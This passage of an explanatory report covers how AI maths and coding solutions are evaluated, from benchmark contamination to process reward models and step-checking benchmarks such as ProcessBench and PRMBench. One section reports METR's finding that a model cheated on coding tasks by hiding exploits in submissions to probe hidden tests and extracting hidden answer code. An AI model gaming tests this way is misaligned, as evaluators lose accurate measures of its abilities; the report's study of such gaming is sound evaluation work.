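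AI solutions to research problems still have serious gaps. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had expert referees grade 39 AI solutions to ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The solutions came from four systems using models that were public in May 2026. For seven of the problems, at least one solution passed, meaning it needed minor revisions at most. But the referees repeatedly found that solutions covered the routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some appealed to "standard arguments" without giving them, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

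### Recall and altered problems

Recall is harder to detect by reading a solution, because a remembered proof can be flawless. One of the ten research problems, in discrete geometry, resembled a problem its author had already solved in print. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof, which supplied the main idea. Abouzaid and colleagues report that several solutions borrowed the earlier paper's phrasing, terminology and labels without citing it. The systems could fetch papers online, so they may have looked the proof up instead of remembering it.

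Altered-problem tests check for recall by comparing a model's scores on a known problem and a changed version of it. GSM-Symbolic varies details such as the numbers in grade-school maths problems, and GSM-NoOp adds irrelevant information to them. Mahdavi and colleagues cite both as evidence that the models of the time were sensitive to such changes and relied more on matching patterns than on formal reasoning. Those results are about older models, but the method still applies to harder problems.

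The earlier functional equation, f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y), has the solutions f(x) = kx. If the minus sign on the right is changed to a plus, the only solution is f(x) = 0, because setting x = y = 0 gives f(0) = 0 and setting x = y then gives 0 = 2x f(x). A model that still answers kx may well have recalled the original. A model that answers 0 has not repeated the old answer, but it may have tried f(x) = 0, seen that it works and stopped there, so the altered problem can reveal recall but not guessing. It is also much easier than the original, so solving it is little evidence that the model could have proved the original result.

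A drop in score on altered problems can have other causes. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant sentence can mislead a model that has never seen the original problem. Scores also vary by chance. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem in both versions of a 30-problem contest, and its attempts are independent, its two scores will differ by three or more problems about a third of the time.

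An unchanged score suggests that the model did not depend on the exact numbers or wording. The model may still have memorized a method, which may be all it needs for a routine word problem.

Using new problems removes the need for a paired comparison. The models could not have memorized the 2026 IMO problems in training, although some of the ideas needed to solve them may have appeared in earlier contests. ProofGrid's abstract symbols make remembered mathematics even less useful, but they also narrow the skill being tested.

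Contamination also affects how to read the older IMO results. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably seen shortlist problems, but argue that this made little difference because they solved so few. This argument works for complete proofs but is weaker for final answers, because a model that remembered answers but not proofs would give many right answers and hardly any sound solutions, as they found. Recall is a less likely explanation for o3's loss in the Open Proof Corpus, because the MathArena problems there dated from 2025.

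### Agents that exploit the test

An agent that can run programs and inspect files has more ways to pass a test without legitimately solving the task. The research organization METR tests such agents on software tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

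METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

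METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. Its standard method counts cheating attempts as failures and gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which two succeed honestly, five succeed by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the evaluator drops the attempts that involved cheating. An ordinary outcome grader would report 70%, although only two of the seven passes were honest, which makes s about 0.29. If a measure is based on the task length at which success falls to 50%, the way cheating is counted determines whether the model is rated as able to do long tasks.

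Counting cheating as failure correctly scores what the model did, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it avoided. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the tasks that remain may be the ones that were hardest to exploit. An exploit that METR failed to detect would count as a success under all three treatments.

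METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It notes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might behave differently in another setup. For its overall judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

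## Step-level verification: how each step gets a score

In step-level verification, an evaluator splits the trace into steps, collects labels for a large set of example steps, and then either trains a checker on those labels or prompts an existing model to act as the checker. The checker scores each step of a new solution, and a simple formula usually combines the scores into one number. The choice of labels matters most, because some labels record whether a step is valid and others whether the solver is likely to reach the right answer from it.

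### Splitting the trace

The simplest way to split a reasoning trace into steps is to start a new one at every sentence or blank line. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a model's line breaks depend on the format of the examples it was trained on, so one model's step may be a single multiplication and another's a whole case analysis. Some methods have a language model split the trace, and *StepWiser* (2025) divides it into coherent chunks. Step length matters because a low score on a long step doesn't show where the error is, while many very short steps contain nothing to judge.

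### Labels from people and from model judges

Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution to compare with the model's. Steps before the first major mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones as incorrect. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. That left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

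Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 80 times as many. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. They were given each problem's final answer but no worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards a particular approach. They marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step.

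The paper describes "neutral" in two ways. The main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The appendix uses it for steps that are correct and appropriate but make no progress. A harmless restatement of the question fits only the appendix's description.

Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current best PRM rated highly. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. As a result of the selection, only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K are correct. Because it favored wrong answers, the dataset probably contains few solutions with a right answer and faulty reasoning, the kind that final-answer grading misses.

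A model judge is a cheaper source of labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a general-purpose model from Alibaba check every step of 860,000 solutions. *SCAN* (2025) describes this approach as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller PRM. The smaller model can also learn to miss the same errors as the judge.

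### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used utility, the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, as the basis for training labels. They computed the labels as follows:

1. Keep the problem and the trace up to and including the step.
2. Have a model, called the completer, finish the solution N times. Each attempt is a rollout.
3. Compare each final answer with the reference, and let K be the number that match.
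4. Record K/N as the soft label. The hard label is 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

With N = 8, Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions. This takes a lot of computation, since a 20-step solution needs 160 rollouts. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a later method, OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error. The search tests a step in the middle, then moves to the later half if any rollout succeeds and to the earlier half if none does. Twenty steps take about five tests, or 40 rollouts. But if the completer recovers from an error, the search can wrongly move to the later half.

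Recovery also makes rollout labels unreliable as measures of validity. Suppose the problem asks for the chance that five dice show at least one repeated number. The quick method is to subtract the chance of no repeats from 1:

1 − (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2)/6⁵ = 1 − 720/7,776 = 49/54

One trace has the wrong product, 620. If the completer redoes the multiplication and reaches 49/54 in six of eight rollouts, the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1.

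Another trace begins with a plan to count the rolls with one pair, two pairs, three of a kind and so on, then add the counts. The plan is valid, but it requires several counts, and the completer might get them all right only one time in ten. The step's expected score is then 0.1, far below that of the false multiplication.

Hard labels don't solve the problem. If a step has a 10% chance of success, eight independent rollouts will all fail 43% of the time, so the valid plan would often count as an error. The false multiplication, with a 75% chance, would count as correct more than 99.99% of the time. A stronger completer would reach the correct answer from more of the valid but difficult steps, but also from more of the mistaken ones.

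Zhang and colleagues describe this as confusing a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, with a value model, which predicts future success. A value model helps a program decide which partial solution to continue. An evaluator who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound needs a judgment of whether each step is correct.

They also trained PRMs on labels from each source and tested them with best-of-N selection. In this test, a PRM scores N solutions to a problem, and the evaluator grades only the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The table gives the average over seven test sets with N = 8.

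| Source of labels | Training solutions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% |

A majority vote did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%. The differences are small, but the order reversed on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first faulty step, where human labels did best and rollouts worst. Only the first two rows use the same solutions, so the human labels' advantage on ProcessBench could partly reflect which solutions people labelled.

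Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the model judge agreed on the location of the first error. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The two sources can still agree on a wrong label, but a recovered error is less likely to go undetected if the judge also has to miss it.

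Other sources of labels are appearing. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that most step labels still come from people or rollouts, and instead bases its own labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

### Turning labels into a checker

A trained PRM is usually a language model with a small extra output layer. After each step i it outputs a score rᵢ between 0 and 1. Training compares this with the label yᵢ and minimizes

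L = −Σ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)]

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. For a step labelled 0, a score of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while a score of 0.2 adds 0.22. A PRM learns to predict whichever labels it is trained on, so one trained on rollout labels forecasts success.

A trained PRM can score every step of a solution in one pass. Each score normally depends only on the problem and the text up to that point, so a correction in step 6 cannot raise the score of step 3. To find an error, the evaluator looks for the first score below some threshold. A stricter threshold lets fewer wrong steps pass but fails more correct ones. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as wrong if the model gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. They chose 20% because the PRM was slightly biased towards approving steps.

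A high score comes with no explanation, and some of the errors their PRM missed look innocuous. In one, the solver wrote that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it actually repeats every 10.

Other checkers write a critique before judging. The simplest is a model judge prompted to examine each step or find the first mistake. Lee and Hockenmaier place "generative verifiers" between judges and ordinary PRMs, because these verifiers write out their reasons and then produce a score based on them. *PRO-Step* (2026) cites GenPRM as an example from maths and extends the approach to questions that a model answers with retrieved documents. For these questions, the checker must judge both whether the logic holds and whether the documents support the step.

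The term "generative" can mislead. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also applies it to PRMs that output only a special symbol for "error" or "no error", because they generate that symbol the same way they generate ordinary text.

Writing a critique takes more computation than producing a number, but a person can read it and dispute a particular claim. A checker that writes critiques may still be judging whether a step tends to lead to a right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. StepWiser trains its judge to reason about each step, but the training labels come from rollouts, so such a judge could learn to write persuasive defences of false steps that usually lead to right answers.

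### Combining the scores

Evaluators need a single score for each solution to rank, accept or reject it. Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of solution A at 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.98, and each of the four steps of solution B at 0.75.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.34 | 0.32 | A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.75 | B |
| Last score | 0.98 | 0.75 | A |

If step 2 of solution A really is wrong, the last score doesn't show it. The product reflects it but still ranks A slightly higher, because B has four mildly doubtful steps. Of the three rules, only the minimum scores A entirely by its one very doubtful step. An average would also rank A higher, by 0.81 to 0.75.

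Which rule makes sense depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues use the product this way, which fits their labels because those stop at the first error. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM to predict whether all the steps so far are correct. With such a PRM, the last score is already an estimate for the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty several times.

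With rollout labels, the last score means something different from the earlier ones. A finished solution has nothing left to complete, so its last label depends only on whether the final answer is right. A rise from 0.40 to 0.98 might mean that the solver recovered from an error or that it got past a hard part.

The product also penalizes longer solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a 4-step solution gets 0.81 and a 20-step solution gets 0.36. Splitting a trace into more steps could therefore lower its score, even though the reasoning hasn't changed.

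The choice has made little difference to best-of-N results. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps as either good or bad, and all four combinations scored between 77.4% and 78.2%. But those tests measure only how often the selected solution has the right answer, and the choice could matter more when the goal is to reject faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that in existing PRMs the lowest score often falls on the final-answer step, so even the minimum can be a check on the answer.

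### Redundant steps

A step can be valid and still add nothing. Lee and Hockenmaier report that researchers often call a step redundant if removing it would not affect the reasoning. ReasonEval, a method for evaluating maths traces, scores validity and redundancy separately.

Three-way labels like those in PRM800K allow separate scores for validity and redundancy, provided that "neutral" means correct but unhelpful. Suppose a checker gives a step a 15% chance of being positive, 80% of being neutral and 5% of being negative. Its validity score is 0.15 + 0.80 = 0.95, and its redundancy score is 0.80. With only a single score, counting neutral steps as good would hide the likely redundancy, while counting them as bad would make a harmless repetition look like a mistake.

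Among maths-specialized models scored with ReasonEval, higher final-answer accuracy did not necessarily come with better steps on hard problems. A high redundancy score isn't always a bad sign. If a solver repeats a multiplication and gets the same result, the second multiplication could be removed without affecting the answer, but it could have exposed an error if the first result had been wrong. Penalizing redundancy too heavily would discourage solvers from checking their work.

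### Why two early studies reached different conclusions

Uesato and colleagues compared ways of training the solver and also tested whether reward models could help choose among its solutions. The model trained to imitate human solutions wrote 96 solutions to each grade-school problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

| Selection method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
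|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The outcome reward model greatly reduced faulty steps, although its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognize correct steps than to check the final answer by working it out itself. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. Even in maths there are exceptions, such as a solution in the paper that states there are "2 days in a day" but still reaches the correct answer of 12 face masks.

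"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" concluded that feedback on answers is enough if only the answers matter, but that to produce sound steps, a model needs feedback on the process or a reward model that has learned to imitate such feedback.

Lightman and colleagues found a much larger advantage for process supervision. Using models based on GPT-4, they generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%.

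The outcome reward model's training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's and contained randomly sampled solutions, while the PRM's contained mostly convincing wrong ones. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. They used three sets of labels: the large PRM's labels for each step, its verdict on each whole solution, and an automatic check of each final answer.

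Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Verdicts from the large PRM also beat final-answer checks, probably because the PRM did not accept solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. Process supervision's advantage over answer checking therefore came partly from more accurate verdicts, and the rest came from knowing where the error was. The large PRM replaced human labellers in this experiment, so its mistakes went into the labels.

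Lightman and colleagues attribute the different conclusions mainly to scale. Their results suggest that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which fits the earlier study's result with 1,560 labelled solutions. The earlier PRM also started from the trained outcome reward model, which probably made the two models more alike. The two studies also used different problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that outcome models do well on GSM8K because its problems need fewer steps, so there are fewer places where an error could go unnoticed.

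The studies differ over whether process supervision produces more right answers, but they disagree less than their headline results suggest. Only Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind those answers, and on that measure they also favoured process feedback or something that imitates it. The 78.2% figure, often the best known for PRMs, is not the share of steps that the PRM judged correctly.

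### Step scores without step labels

Several methods try to get step scores from data that is easier to collect than step labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives them from labels for whole solutions and needs no separate step-labelling stage. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) starts from an ordinary reward model, whose scores partway through a response are mostly noise. During training, it penalises differences between each intermediate score and the final score, as well as sudden jumps between neighbouring scores. With these penalties, the score at any point approximates the final score expected from that point.

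The resulting model is a value model as defined above, and Nikulkov says that its scores reflect the expected outcome, not the quality of the text so far. The model did far worse on ProcessBench than a leading PRM trained on step labels, though that PRM was about nine times larger.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use a language model's probabilities to assess the steps of a solution, without step labels or reference answers. They insert a "+" after each step presumed correct and a "−" after the presumed first error, then read the probability the model assigns to each mark.

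Suppose that, for a three-step solution, the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and "−" the remainder each time. The possible verdicts are then:

| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.07 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.29 |

Step 2 is the most plausible first error. The actual method adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and evaluates many solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. However, the model gave very high scores to marks that put the error in the same position in every solution, whether or not they were correct. The researchers added a correction for this, then trained a PRM to find error positions with high combined scores.

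In best-of-8 selection on three maths test sets, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1%, and an otherwise identical PRM trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. The unsupervised PRM beat majority voting by up to 6.9 percentage points when choosing among 256 solutions from a very small model, but its advantage was smaller with larger models. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors.

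"Unsupervised" describes the training signal, but the solutions came from PRM800K, where most were chosen using reference answers. The method might behave differently on solutions that weren't selected this way. It also has no outside source of truth, so if the underlying model consistently marks a particular fallacy as correct, scoring more solutions together may only make that mistake more consistent.

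### Scores that carry a reliability estimate

An ordinary PRM might give two steps the same score of 0.75 even though it has good grounds for one and little basis for the other. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, address this with BetaPRM, which outputs a predicted chance of success, μ, and a concentration, κ, that indicates how firmly the model holds that prediction. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. Its standard deviation is

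σ = √[μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)]

With μ = 0.75, a κ of 4 gives σ = 0.19, and a κ of 60 gives σ = 0.06.

The training data record how many of 16 rollouts succeeded from each step. A standard PRM treats 12 successes as an exact target of 0.75, although another 16 rollouts from the same step could easily produce 10 or 14. BetaPRM learns to predict a curve that makes the observed count probable. A sharp curve in the wrong place produces a larger loss than a flatter one, so training favors flatter, less certain curves where the model's predictions tend to miss. A further penalty discourages high κ when μ is far from the observed rate.

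Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on maths and related problems with images, using it to select the best of 16 solutions. The selection rule took the average step score and subtracted a penalty for steps with high σ. BetaPRM raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over standard PRMs built on the same four underlying models. The two kinds of PRM were about equally good at finding faulty steps.

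The estimate can also save computation. Li and colleagues generated solutions in batches and stopped once the leading solution's pessimistic score exceeded every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, they generated new continuations from a weak or uncertain step in a competing solution. In tests with two of the underlying models, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 full solutions, and accuracy rose slightly.

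The reliability estimate applies to the forecast of success, not to the validity of the step. If solvers almost always recover from a particular multiplication error, BetaPRM can learn to give that step a high μ and a high κ. The high κ then marks the score as very reliable, even though a grader of reasoning should reject it.

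## How well step checkers find errors, and what they miss

To test a step checker, researchers need solutions whose errors someone has already located. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 of them. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions to maths problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the checker must name the first faulty step or declare every step correct.

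Three people with doctoral-level expertise in maths labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. If no three agreed, Zheng and colleagues dropped the solution. This removed about 30% of the data, probably including many of the most debatable cases. The labels stop at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. For example, if step 3 wrongly concludes that x = 2, step 4 may do correct algebra on the wrong number.

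The score combines two accuracies. Let E be the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the right step, and C the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. Then

F1 = 2EC/(E + C)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of E and C, which is closer to the lower of the two. In most other fields, F1 combines precision and recall instead. With E = 0.90 and C = 0.50, F1 is 0.90/1.40, or 0.64, while the ordinary average is 0.70. A checker that approves everything has C = 1 and E = 0, so its F1 is zero. Its plain accuracy would be 35%, because 1,179 of the 3,400 solutions are correct throughout. F1 weights the two accuracies equally, so a checker that finds half the errors and passes 90% of the sound solutions would also score 0.64.

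The labels are further evidence that solutions with right answers can contain faulty reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% had at least one faulty step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solvers were 2024 models, and the rate rose with difficulty for all of them.

### More kinds of error

ProcessBench does not record what kind of error a checker missed. *PRMBench* (2025) sorts errors into nine categories, including redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. Song, Su and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite each to contain a particular kind of error. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Its score, PRMScore, covers every step and combines how well a checker recognizes correct steps with how well it recognizes faulty ones. Random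 guessing scores 50, and people scored 83.8.

Planting errors lets researchers test checkers on many examples of rare kinds of error, but planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that solvers make on their own. Volunteers who reviewed a tenth of the items found a little over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so some labels are probably wrong. A checker built only to judge validity will also lose points for passing redundant steps, though it arguably should pass them.

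Several PRMs accepted almost every step. Two of them recognized at least 95% of the correct steps but, on average, only 17% of the faulty ones.

Song and colleagues also compared PRMScore with best-of-8 selection, which is scored only on final answers. Seven PRMs ranged from 47.0 to 65.5 on PRMScore, but their selection results all fell between 72.7% and 75.1%, and the two rankings were essentially unrelated. The PRM from Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore and the second-best selection result. The selection results are so close that their order may be mostly noise, but they cannot replace a test of error detection. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also treats error detection and selection performance as different properties, and recommends reporting a step-level score alongside answer accuracy.

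### The best scores

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on both benchmarks among the trained PRMs it compares. Its checker reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all the later steps, then writes a short analysis before giving its verdict. The table compares it with other PRMs and with general models simply prompted to find the first error.

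| Checker | Type | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | PRM, rollout labels | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | PRM that writes a critique | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM that writes a critique | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini | General reasoning model | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| People | | – | 83.8 |

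On ProcessBench, the best trained PRM in the table scores 12 points below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that scored 87.9. The ProofGrid results suggest that current models are far stronger, so a general critic today could probably score higher than that.

The order reverses on PRMBench, where GPRM scores higher than o1-mini. Part of GPRM's lead may come from familiarity. PRMBench consists of errors planted in PRM800K solutions, and GPRM's training included deliberately planted errors and hard examples from PRM800K. o1-mini's score also comes from a sample of only 394 items.

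The separate accuracies on flawed and sound solutions explain some of o1-mini's lead on ProcessBench. On Omni-MATH, the two checkers located almost the same share of errors, 74.8% for o1-mini and 72.5% for GPRM-14B. GPRM-14B trailed mainly because it raised more false alarms, passing only 78.3% of the sound solutions compared with o1-mini's 91.7%. Weaker checkers more often miss errors. Gadetsky and colleagues note that recognizing correct solutions is generally easier than finding errors in flawed ones, and that their model-judge baseline got worse at finding errors on harder sets. Their unsupervised PRM beat that baseline by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench.

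### How much the labels matter

The PRMs in the table differ in size and underlying model as well as in their labels. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) built every checker on the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. They trained each checker on the same 80,000 solutions but with different labels. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-8B-Base, labelled the solutions.

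With labels from eight rollouts per step, the checker averaged 27.7 F1 on ProcessBench. On Omni-MATH, it located 11.5% of the first errors and rejected 46% of the sound solutions.

Their alternative, called CPMI, needs no rollouts. It measures how much a step s shifts the labelling model towards the right answer A and away from plausible wrong answers W, given the question q:

r = ln [p(A | q, s)/p(A | q)] − average over W of ln [p(W | q, s)/p(W | q)]

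Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.3 and halves the probability of each wrong one. Then r = ln 3 − ln 0.5, or about 1.79. A step that multiplies the probability of every answer by the same factor has r = 0.

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Labelling time relative to rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 27.7 | 1.00 |
| Rollouts plus a measure of progress since the last step | 36.6 | 1.17 |
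| CPMI | 34.6 | 0.16 |
| Rollouts for the first step, CPMI for the rest | 36.8 | 0.30 |
| Rollouts for the first step, random values for the rest | 18.7 | – |

Rollout labels did worse than everything except the random control, which fits the earlier comparison of label sources. All the scores in this table are low, even though Lee and colleagues set each checker's threshold to give the best F1 on each dataset. CPMI still measures progress towards the answer, so it would probably reward a lucky guess such as f(x) = kx.

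### What a located error is worth

If a 12-step solution ends in a wrong answer, final-answer grading records only the failure, while a step checker can identify step 7 as the one where the reasoning went wrong. A person can then examine one step instead of twelve, a solver can restart from step 6, and a developer can count which kinds of mistake recur. A step checker can also reject a right answer that rests on a bad argument. Final-answer grading can do none of this, however good its answer key is, and this is the best reason to use step checkers despite their mistakes.

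It is hard to tell from published scores how often checkers catch bad arguments that reach right answers. Of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, 500 have wrong answers and 259 have right ones. GPRM-14B located the error in 72.5% of the 759, or about 550. If those 550 included all 500 solutions with wrong answers, it found only about 50 of the 259 that final-answer grading would have passed. The true number is probably much higher, but the F1 score would be the same either way.

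As with answer checkers, false alarms become more of a problem as solvers improve. Suppose a strong solver writes 1,000 solutions to Omni-MATH problems and 950 are sound. A checker with GPRM-14B's false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 206 of the sound ones. Even if it also flagged all 50 flawed solutions, about four out of five flags would be false. At o1-mini's rate, there would be about 79 false alarms, still more than the 50 flawed solutions.

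### What the checkers miss

PRMBench's categories show where even a good PRM falls short of people.

| What the checker must notice | People | GPRM-14B |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | 84.8 | 80.3 |
| A contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 76.1 |
| A redundant step | 80.2 | 69.5 |
| A missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 65.9 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 64.8 |

The gap is under 5 points for false statements and almost 16 for missing conditions. An omission is hard to catch because no line contains it. Suppose a problem asks for the largest x with |x − 2| = 3. A solver writes x − 2 = 3, gets x = 5 and stops. Neither line is wrong and 5 is the correct answer, but the solver never checked whether the other case, x − 2 = −3, gives a larger number. ProcessBench's annotators could mark a missing condition or justification as an error, but they had to assign it to a particular step. Two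 readers could agree that a case is missing but disagree about which step should have covered it.

Some errors appear only when steps are combined. If step 2 chooses k to be larger than a, and step 5 sets a = k + 1, each choice may be fine alone, but they contradict each other. The 14 trained PRMs that Song and colleagues tested averaged 58.1 on contradictions between steps, not far above guessing. In their opening example, step 5 of a solution by OpenAI's o1 contradicts step 3, and the Math-Shepherd PRM approved it. Ordinary PRMs receive the earlier steps but not their own verdicts on them. In one test by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, a checker without its earlier verdicts found the first error but then misjudged later steps in 45.1% of cases. Supplying the verdicts reduced this to 35.5%.

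A solver may also withdraw a wrong step. Suppose step 4 calls 91 a prime number, and step 6 notices that 91 = 7 × 13 and corrects the argument. A grader looking for the first error should mark step 4, but a grader who cares about the argument the solver ended up with should not. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a PRM that follows the state of the argument instead. At each step it estimates the chance b that a sound argument breaks and the chance r that a broken one is repaired. If v is the chance that the argument was valid before the step, the chance afterwards is

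v(1 − b) + (1 − v)r

If the score starts at v = 1, a false step with b = 0.8 lowers it to 0.20. If the next step withdraws the error, with b = 0 and r = 0.9, the score recovers to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.92.

Removing the repair term lowered the PRM's ProcessBench score from 65.8 to 64.5. When the PRM guided a search for solutions, accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points without the term. ProcessBench is a poor test of repair because it scores only whether the first error is located. Training data on recoveries are also scarce, because PRM800K's labels generally stop at the first error. Gan and colleagues had to use a model judge to produce examples of recoveries to study.

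Letting the checker read ahead is another way to handle detours. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that without the later steps, a checker marked the wrong step as the error in 37.6% of cases and missed the error in 13.2%. With the later steps visible, it marked the wrong step in 15.7%. They attribute the improvement largely to exploratory steps that look mistaken until the solver uses them. Reading ahead could also introduce hindsight bias if a neat ending makes an unjustified step look sound.

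How a solution is divided into steps also affects the score. The solutions' own paragraph breaks were so inconsistent that Zheng and colleagues removed them all and had a model insert new ones. A checker that does well on this reformatted text may do worse on raw traces. Long steps also make the test easier. If a ten-line solution has only two steps, a checker that can detect an error but not locate it still has a fair chance of picking the right step.

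Step checkers are mostly untested on very long traces. Solutions in ProcessBench average between 5 and 9 steps, and even on the olympiad sets fewer than one in ten has 15 or more. False alarms add up over longer traces. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently each time, would pass 85% of sound 8-step solutions but only 13% of sound 100-step ones. To pass 85% of the 100-step solutions, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.16% per step. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the decline may be less steep.

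Checkers may also wrongly reject valid solutions that take an unexpected route, and PRMBench's category for these is a weak test of that. All 165 of its alternative solutions are correct, so a checker that rarely flags errors scores well. MetaMath-13B, an older maths model, scored 99.5 in this category, above the 96.2 that people scored, but only 49.4 overall. The alternatives also came from a model that was not required to make them unusual. ProcessBench may under-represent original solutions too. Its annotators hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The annotators were told to check every step regardless, but an argument unlike the reference is harder to approve with confidence, and solutions they disagreed on were likely to be dropped.

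### Beyond mathematics

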